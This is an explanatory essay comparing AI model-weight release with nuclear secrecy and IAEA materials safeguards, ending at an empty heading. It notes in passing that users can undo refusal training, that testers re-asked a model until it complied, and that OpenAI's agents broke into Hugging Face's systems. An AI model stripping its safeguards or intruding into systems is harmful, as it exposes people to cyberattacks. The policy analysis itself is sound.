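# What nuclear, telecommunications and biotechnology governance can teach about releasing AI model weights

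## What publishing model weights means, and why earlier technologies are consulted

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model responds to an input. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run, copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Capable models are only a few years old, so the governments and companies deciding about such releases have little direct experience to go on. Many of them look to earlier technologies that governments had to make decisions about, including nuclear physics, encryption, the telephone network and genetic engineering.

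### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model performs a very long calculation that turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result into a prediction of the text that should come next. The weights start out arbitrary. During training, a program runs the model on examples, trillions of word fragments for the largest models, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the predictions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that reported to the president on this subject in 2024, notes that performance also depends on the model's design, training data and training procedure. But the weights are the costly product of all three, and someone who has them and the code to run them does not need to repeat the training.

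The result is large for a computer file but very small for a strategic asset. A trillion weights (also called parameters) at one byte each take up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the download is only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It is this small because Moonshot AI stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. This accounts for 1.4 terabytes before any overhead. The download fits on an ordinary external drive and takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

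Most people use closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, by typing into a website or sending requests from their own software to the developer's servers. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can log or refuse it, close the user's account, fix a safeguard quickly or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the code and training data are also public. Its users can run it without the developer's servers.

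They can also change it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, such as text in a language that the original data hardly covered. Because the weights already encode most of what the model can do, fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Other techniques need no new data. Quantization stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. People do this on a large scale. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, put the number of models derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family at over 100,000 in March 2026. By December the figure was above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of a report by Hugging Face, the main platform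 for sharing models.

### What the developer gives up

A downloaded model is an exact copy that works without any connection to the company that made it, so nobody can recall a release. Hugging Face can delete a file from its site, but people who already have it can pass it on by other routes. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to target with a takedown order. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after publication can do little more than warn people about it.

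The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Some monitoring remains possible, at least for the biggest models, because few users own the hardware to run them. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, Willison found seven companies already offering it as a hosted service, and each could in principle monitor its own customers. But someone who wants to hide their use can run the model on private machines, where no provider sees the requests.

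Finally, users can remove a model's refusals. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and this training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. AISI did not need to do this in its own tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied. Users also find prompts that get round the refusals of closed models, and NTIA cites research in which fine-tuning through a developer's own hosted service removed them. The developer of a closed model can respond to such a discovery for all users at once,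 whereas releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model does not change the copies people already have.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can rely only on the safeguards it applied beforehand. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Weakening a skill is plausibly more durable than training a model to decline to use it, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train the skill back in.

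### The benefits claimed for openness

Much the same facts support publishing. Because the model can run anywhere, a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to an outside company. A business can build on it without fearing that a supplier will alter or retire it, since nobody can withdraw it. Researchers can also study its internal workings, and AISI's Model Transparency team does safety research that requires access to weights.

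Competition is another claimed benefit. In a public consultation notice in the Federal Register, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA observed that smaller firms could add value by adjusting models that large developers had paid to train, and that concentrating access in a few organisations might hold back innovation. Prices give this some support. On test tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12.

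A more political version of the argument is that published weights make countries less dependent on a few suppliers. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) accuses Western developers of building an oligopoly in which a few companies and countries monopolise the benefits of AI. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency writing about Chinese products, which by its account made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year. That interest does not make the argument wrong. A country that moves from American hosted services to Chinese weights gains a model that no one can switch off, but it still depends on a supplier for its next one. The weights may also come with conditions. The licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with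 Moonshot before any commercial use.

### Dual use and marginal risk

A dual-use technology is useful for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Computer security is the clearest example in AI, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an experiment in which the model's successor, GLM-5.3, was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. People who accept that these models can help both sides disagree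 about whether defenders or attackers benefit more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Publishing a model that could do harm makes matters worse only to the extent that it adds risk beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. This added risk is called the marginal risk. Under NTIA's three conditions, the risk must be greater than that from comparable closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open-weight models already in circulation, which no new rule can retrieve. The same conditions apply to benefits, though advocates of openness tend to overlook this. Help with medical research,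 for example, counts as a benefit of open weights only to the extent that a closed model could not have given the same help.

Kimi K3 is an example of such a comparison. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, reached step 11, and the best closed American models averaged 28.5. Publishing Kimi K3 therefore did not raise the highest level of AI capability. However, the testers had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions of the closed models, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its publication therefore helps attackers who cannot get past a closed model's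 safeguards. They can now use a model that reaches step 17 on average instead of step 11, and that completed the attack in one run out of ten. It is harder to say how much this would matter outside the laboratory, because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

Marginal risk is the right quantity to assess, but assessing it one release at a time can mislead. In a series of slightly more capable models, each release can add little risk while the total becomes large. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that most research examines models that have already been released, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. The Kimi K3 test is a partial exception. Moonshot opened the hosted version on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July,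 and the two institutes published their results on 23 July.

### Where open-weight models stand

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Chinese developers had five of the six highest scores in mid-November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 46 points, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33. The highest-scoring non-Chinese models were Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, with 31, and Mistral Large 4, with 26. A restriction on American developers alone would not affect the leading open-weight models.

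AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It compared each open-weight model with the earlier closed model whose results it matched. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

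Other measurements give similar but not identical lags. Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, but it used its own index, so the difference between the two estimates does not show that the gap has widened again. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix the vulnerabilities they find before similar abilities become available without safeguards, but it does not promise that the interval will stay the same. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and its July figures do not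 predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### Five questions for the older cases

History is worth consulting on the release of model weights because nobody can reverse the decision and the best evidence may come too late. In February 2024, before it chose monitoring over restriction, NTIA held a consultation that included a question about which insights from other countries or "other societal systems" would be most useful. Nuclear technology, telecommunications and biotechnology offer six well-documented cases: the secrecy of nuclear physicists from 1939, the inspection of nuclear materials under Atoms for Peace, US export controls on encryption, the opening of the American telephone network to other companies' equipment, the pause in recombinant DNA research, and the dispute over publishing experiments on H5N1 influenza. US policy on model weights between 2024 and 2026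 is a seventh case, in which officials applied some of the older tools directly to AI.

There are enough precedents that people can cite whichever one supports the policy they want, such as uranium for control or encryption for openness. Asking the same questions about every precedent makes such selective citation harder.

1. What was controlled? It may have been a material, a finished product, a connection to a network or a piece of knowledge, and a tool that works on one may be useless on another. Weights are information, but unlike a scientific paper they do the work themselves once someone runs them.

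2. How easily could others copy it? Copying a weight file takes hours and no expertise. Where copying demanded a factory or years of practice, secrecy had more to work with.

3. Could anyone reverse a release? Officials who can revoke a permission can afford to experiment with it. For published weights the answer is no, which makes the cases where it was yes weaker guides.

4. Did experts agree on the harm? Researchers who share a fear may restrain themselves without a law. Over open weights they are divided, as the exchange between Delangue and Papadatos suggests.

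5. Did a later control point exist? A control point is a step, such as obtaining a material or a chip, at which an authority can observe or stop misuse. If there is one further along, the spread of knowledge need not mean the spread of weapons. For weights the obvious candidate is the hardware: NTIA notes that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have someone to reach. Epoch AI found in August 2025, however, that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the performance of the frontier within a year or less.

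## Secrecy in nuclear physics, 1939 to 1979

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium atom, and they published almost immediately. If this splitting, called fission, released further neutrons, each could split another atom, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Nobody yet knew which materials a government would need to restrict, so people could control only information. For the next eighteen months, mainly physicists rather than governments tried to do so.

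### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought the idea was unworkable and that secrecy was alien to science.

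After hearing about fission in January 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep the subject quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent, which his colleague Isidor Rabi thought was far too high to ignore if the result could kill them. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard thought they should act as though it would.

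On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that American physicists might decide to stop publishing on fission neutrons. He promised to cable if they did. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and said he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

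The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then outvoted Fermi and decided against publishing, so Fermi asked the journal to hold the papers. The French note made Fermi want to publish after all, but Szilard objected that the number of neutrons per fission, the crucial fact, was still unpublished.

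At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it could work.

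Joliot refused, partly because he believed in open science, but he also had practical reasons. He knew of the scheme only from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia, and doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much nearer than a bomb. Papers circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. Finally, an American news service had reported a finding by the Washington group as though it were the same discovery. That group had seen only a harmless side effect, but the French cited the report when they replied that the proposal came too late.

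On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the German war office soon had a secret project. Weart's view that Szilard came "within an inch of success" seems generous. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of learning about fission. Few laboratories could yet measure the neutrons, so French silence would have caused some delay, but it could not have stopped other countries from measuring them.

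### Voluntary review by the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the neutral United States kept publishing, and the government's uranium committee left that decision to them. As late as April 1940, an admiral observing one of the committee's meetings merely suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

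Szilard first withheld a paper of his own, in which he concluded that a reactor would probably be feasible. He persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay another, in which Turner predicted that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement on carbon, but George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side. Szilard also saw that secrecy would hurt some physicists more than others, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications before they had established a reputation.

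Persuading physicists one by one could not reach those who did not know that their work was sensitive. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley described the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, to set up a general system of review. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and asked journal editors to send it any paper on fission before printing. Its members cleared the harmless papers and restricted the rest to a small circle of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit.

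The editors agreed, and within a few weeks American journals had stopped printing sensitive fission research, although no law required this. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, it submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*. Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked a year earlier: France was falling, which changed many minds, and authors could expect to keep the credit for their discoveries. A few editors also handled nearly all important American physics, whereas model weights can be published without an editor.

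### What the graphite secret was worth

Fermi's withheld measurement of neutron absorption in carbon became the standard example of successful secrecy. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work as a moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption, and German physicists concentrated on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argued that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

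Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the wartime measurements and reached a different conclusion. Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value of 3.15, although Park and colleagues attribute the match to lucky errors. Bothe's figure was 7.5, give or take 1, and a German calculation at the time put the highest workable value at 7.8. His graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

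Bothe did not know that his graphite contained boron, but Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found it within months. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany was also desperately short of coke, the raw material, even for steelmaking. American graphite was only marginally good enough until physicists came across an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. The government then commandeered the largest manufacturer's production. Publishing Fermi's number would have shown the Germans that pure carbon worked, but they would still have lacked a supply of it.

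Germany may not have had much of a bomb effort to slow down. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme and would have needed to start one by about mid-1940 to have any chance of producing a few weapons. Their account suggests that a different secret mattered more. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, worked out that a bomb was practical and sent their memorandum to the British government instead of publishing it. German physicists never reached the same understanding, and nobody in authority asked them to. Publishing the memorandum might have prompted German leaders to decide whether to build a bomb, a decision they never faced.

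### What the Soviet Union learned

Secrecy largely failed against the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Ord dates this to 1940. Historians usually credit the inference to Georgy Flerov, a young physicist. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) quotes his April 1942 letter to Stalin, in which he mocked the objection that a solution to the uranium problem would be too good to be true. By then the Soviet government had more direct evidence. In September 1941, two months after Britain completed the MAUD report, its secret study of whether a bomb was feasible, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had passed on a summary.

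Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union detailed technical documents. By one Soviet estimate, its spies obtained 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Money was a minor motive, since many of the agents were communists and the Soviet Union was then an ally. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The first Soviet test came in 1949. According to Houghton, who has studied American atomic intelligence, this was almost four years before the earliest date that American officials and scientists had thought probable.

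Published research sometimes had less effect than stolen documents. McMillan and Abelson's letter was published in June 1940, but Soviet scientists found it only three years later, after espionage had drawn their attention to plutonium. Ord adds that Soviet researchers published work on graphite as a moderator, but the countries that could have used it apparently overlooked it. The United States revealed perhaps the most valuable fact, that a bomb could work, when it bombed Hiroshima. This mattered because governments hesitated to spend enormous sums on something that might be impossible.

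### The Smyth Report and Restricted Data

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned the account because he expected the scientists to disperse after the war and talk. By releasing much of what they knew, he could make clear what was still secret and threaten to prosecute anyone who disclosed it.

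The Smyth Report described in general terms how the project had produced its materials, and left out key technical details. Groves's team had also meant to omit a sentence about a problem in running reactors, but it appeared in the first version and they cut it from the second. Soviet readers later compared the two versions line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

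In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress based secrecy on how dangerous information would be if other people learned it, whereas Groves had considered what they were bound to find out. The act defined a category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the government had decided that publication was safe. Anything that fits the definition is secret from its creation, without an official having to classify it as is normally required. This rule was later nicknamed "born secret". Read literally, it applies even to information that someone with no security clearance works out from library books. Congress loosened the act in 1954 to allow for civilian nuclear power, but kept the category.

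In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a conversation from 2014, the historian of nuclear secrecy says that even military planners expected most wartime secrecy to end soon after the war. Wellerstein also quotes a September 1945 memo to President Truman from Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research. Bush thought that the secret lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes, and that the government could not hide the underlying science from Russia without also hiding it from most American scientists.

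### United States v. The Progressive

The born-secret rule had its only major court test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin. He drew on published sources, interviews and authorised visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy excluded citizens from the debate on nuclear policy while protecting very little. The Department of Energy obtained the draft, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication. Federal judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

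The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government replied that some of it had never been public, and that harmless facts can become dangerous once someone selects and combines them. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since only a country with large resources could build such a weapon. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He weighed the serious infringement of press freedom if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the risk that a mistake in the other direction might open the way to nuclear annihilation.

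Disclosures outside the courtroom ended the injunction. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a relevant report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. That summer Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described similar material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin daily, printed it on 16 September. The government moved to drop its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the government can treat a private citizen's own deductions as secret. In the 1990s, judges considered a related question, whether computer code is speech.

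The government's point about combining public facts was reasonable, because a good synthesis saves readers work. But an injunction binds particular people, and Hansen was not one of them. By suing, the government also showed that it considered Morland's article worth suppressing, which drew attention to the subject among people inclined to try the same thing.

### Three readings of the history

Researchers interested in AI have drawn different lessons from these events. Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, although this may not have made much difference. She also concluded that Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

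Later research on graphite suggests that the German delay was even smaller. The claim about Joliot is too strong for Germany, where publication prompted officially supported research on nuclear energy but, if Popp and colleagues are right, not a weapons programme. Szilard's clearest achievement may be that his failed campaign got physicists used to reviewing publications for security, a system that grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein emphasised this effect to Grace.

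Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. He concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because their lead would be too short. His cases fit this range, from two months for the MAUD summary to about two years for news of plutonium. However, Ord himself raises the objection that most of these cases involve Soviet intelligence, which was unusually capable and had ideological sympathisers in the right places. German and Japanese spies apparently achieved little. The Soviet Union also got the ideas long before it had a weapon, because it still had to find uranium and build an industry.

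In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and judged secrecy important and perhaps harmful. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works by Hatz (2025), they argue that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

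Good evidence supports the first effect. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, filed away the MAUD report without showing it to the scientists. According to Szilard, Briggs had also proposed in 1940 to leave Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own research because the subject was secret. The effect on trust is harder to separate from other causes. Soviet intelligence reported in early 1945 that the United States and Britain were quietly buying up the world's uranium, which probably made the Soviet Union more suspicious of its allies. But the Baruch Plan also ran into the growing hostility of the Cold War and Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance, and greater openness would not have removed either.

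### Keeping a file secret and withdrawing one

Keeping unpublished weights secret is a different problem from withdrawing published ones. The nuclear record on secrecy is mixed. Breit's committee kept important results out of print, but Los Alamos could not keep its documents from Soviet agents. A weight file is in one respect easier to protect than atomic knowledge, because it can be kept on a limited number of guarded machines and nobody can memorize it. Atomic knowledge was spread among the scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project, who numbered 6,000 to 10,000 by an estimate that Ord quotes.

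If a thief does get the file, however, the loss is greater. Soviet scientists needed years and a new industry to use their 10,000 pages, whereas someone who steals a model needs only suitable computers. Rivals may not need to steal anything. Three groups independently found in March 1939 that fission releases neutrons. Rivals cannot rediscover the exact numbers in another company's file in the same way, but they can train a model that does much the same things. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, which suggests that guarding a file well may not delay rivals for long.

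The nuclear precedents all suggest that withdrawing information after publication does not work. Cutting a sentence from the Smyth Report drew attention to it, and the injunction against *The Progressive* became pointless once one newspaper had printed Hansen's letter. But governments kept more control after publication in nuclear physics than they do after weights are published. McMillan and Abelson's letter was of no use to Soviet scientists until they understood why it mattered, and then they still needed uranium and reactors. Governments could still control materials, and much of postwar nuclear governance came to depend on accounting for and inspecting them. For published weights, the only comparable material is computer hardware.

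## Atoms for Peace and the inspection of nuclear materials

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union already knew how to build an atomic bomb, and that other countries, possibly all of them, eventually would too. The policy that grew out of his speech relied more on tracking uranium and plutonium than on hiding how a bomb works, because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other.

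### Access in return for inspection

In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would guard the stock and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in countries short of power. The proposal did not include inspection, and Eisenhower said one of its attractions was that governments could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up worldwide inspection.

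The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, never held much of a stockpile of nuclear material, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. But a government that sold a reactor for research or electricity wanted some assurance that the buyer would not use it for weapons, and checking this became the agency's best-known job. Its early inspections covered only particular items, such as a reactor that a supplier had sold on that condition, so a country could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and build another next door that they never saw.

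The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed this gap for the countries that joined. Those without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested weapons before 1967, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

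By June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, but their terms differ greatly. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors voluntarily and only to selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections still cover only specified items.

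### How inspectors keep the accounts

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The country first declares to the IAEA the layout of each nuclear facility, the material it will hold, and how that material will move through it. The agency uses this information to divide the facility into zones called material balance areas, choosing the boundaries so that operators can measure all the material that enters or leaves.

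The operators then take stock periodically and compare what they find with what their books say should be there. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that the operators measure at the end. A plant that starts with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg should have 80 kg left. If the staff find 79.6 kg, the MUF is 0.4 kg. Whether this is worrying depends on the form of the material. Staff can count fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, so their MUF should be exactly zero. Powders and liquids cling to equipment and can't be measured perfectly, so a small MUF is normal in a plant that processes them.

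Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. After verifying a container, an inspector can close it with a loop of wire or optical fibre and a seal that shows any tampering. Each seal can be identified individually, and electronic seals record every opening. If the seal is intact and the camera recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement without repeating it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. People sometimes break seals by accident or in emergencies, so a broken seal does not prove that anyone took material, and only a new measurement can show whether any is missing.

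During an inspection, IAEA staff compare the plant's records with the country's reports, count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. They may also wipe surfaces to look for traces of undeclared material. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The IAEA judges whether a loss is large enough to matter using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that best sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent.

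These thresholds allow for losses during manufacture. One significant quantity is commonly understood to be roughly enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb (Moore 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). Some critics consider the thresholds far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* repeats a proposal to cut both by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg for plutonium.

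Inspectors also have to notice that material is missing before it can be made into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and uranium below 20 per cent enrichment three to twelve months.

### What a half-per-cent error hides

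The IAEA glossary gives 0.5 per cent as the expected uncertainty in measuring plutonium at factories that make plutonium fuel. For a store of 100 kg, that is an error of 0.5 kg, or a sixteenth of a significant quantity. For 8,000 kg, it is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

The amount that could disappear unnoticed is larger still, because 0.5 per cent is a standard deviation, a typical error, and some errors will be larger. If the errors follow a bell curve, and inspectors want the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real loss each to be at most one in twenty, they can reliably detect only losses of about 3.3 standard deviations or more. That is 1.6 kg in the small store and about 130 kg in the large one.

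*Ending reprocessing in Japan* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2013) gives the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant as about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. Reprocessing means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA glossary lists an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for reprocessing, or about 80 kg a year at that output.

An older Japanese plant, at Tokai, had such a gap in its accounts. By January 2003 it had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium over 25 years, 206 kg less than originally estimated. An official quoted in Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) attributed most of the shortfall to measurement problems and miscalculation. This is plausible, since the estimate of the fuel's original plutonium content was uncertain. But the shortfall equaled almost 26 significant quantities, and the accounts alone could not prove that all the plutonium was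 still there.

Operators can reduce the problem by taking inventory more often. If they split 8,000 kg into twelve monthly balances, the 0.5 per cent error in each is 3.3 kg. A thief could still take a little every month, so inspectors also add up the differences over time and use seals and cameras to detect thefts too small to show up in the measurements. Takubo and von Hippel recommend that Japan stop separating plutonium altogether.

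### Why the accounts would not balance for a file

Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. If an AI developer applied the material balance equation to a closed model's weights, it would count one file at the start of the year, no transfers in or out, and one file at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero whether or not someone had stolen a copy. Better instruments would not help, since a computer can already check every bit of a file.

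The significant quantity has no useful equivalent for model weights either. Someone who diverts plutonium has to accumulate several kilograms, and each bomb uses some up, but a single copy of a model can be duplicated any number of times. Recovering stolen plutonium reduces what the thief holds, whereas police who seize a hard drive do not know how many copies of the model remain.

Other parts of the nuclear system carry over better to weights that have not been published. A developer can restrict access to the machines that hold them, log every use, and limit outgoing traffic so that a file of a terabyte or more cannot leave quickly. These measures control how weights leave the machines and do not rely on missing inventory to reveal a theft, but they serve no purpose once the weights are published.

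### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

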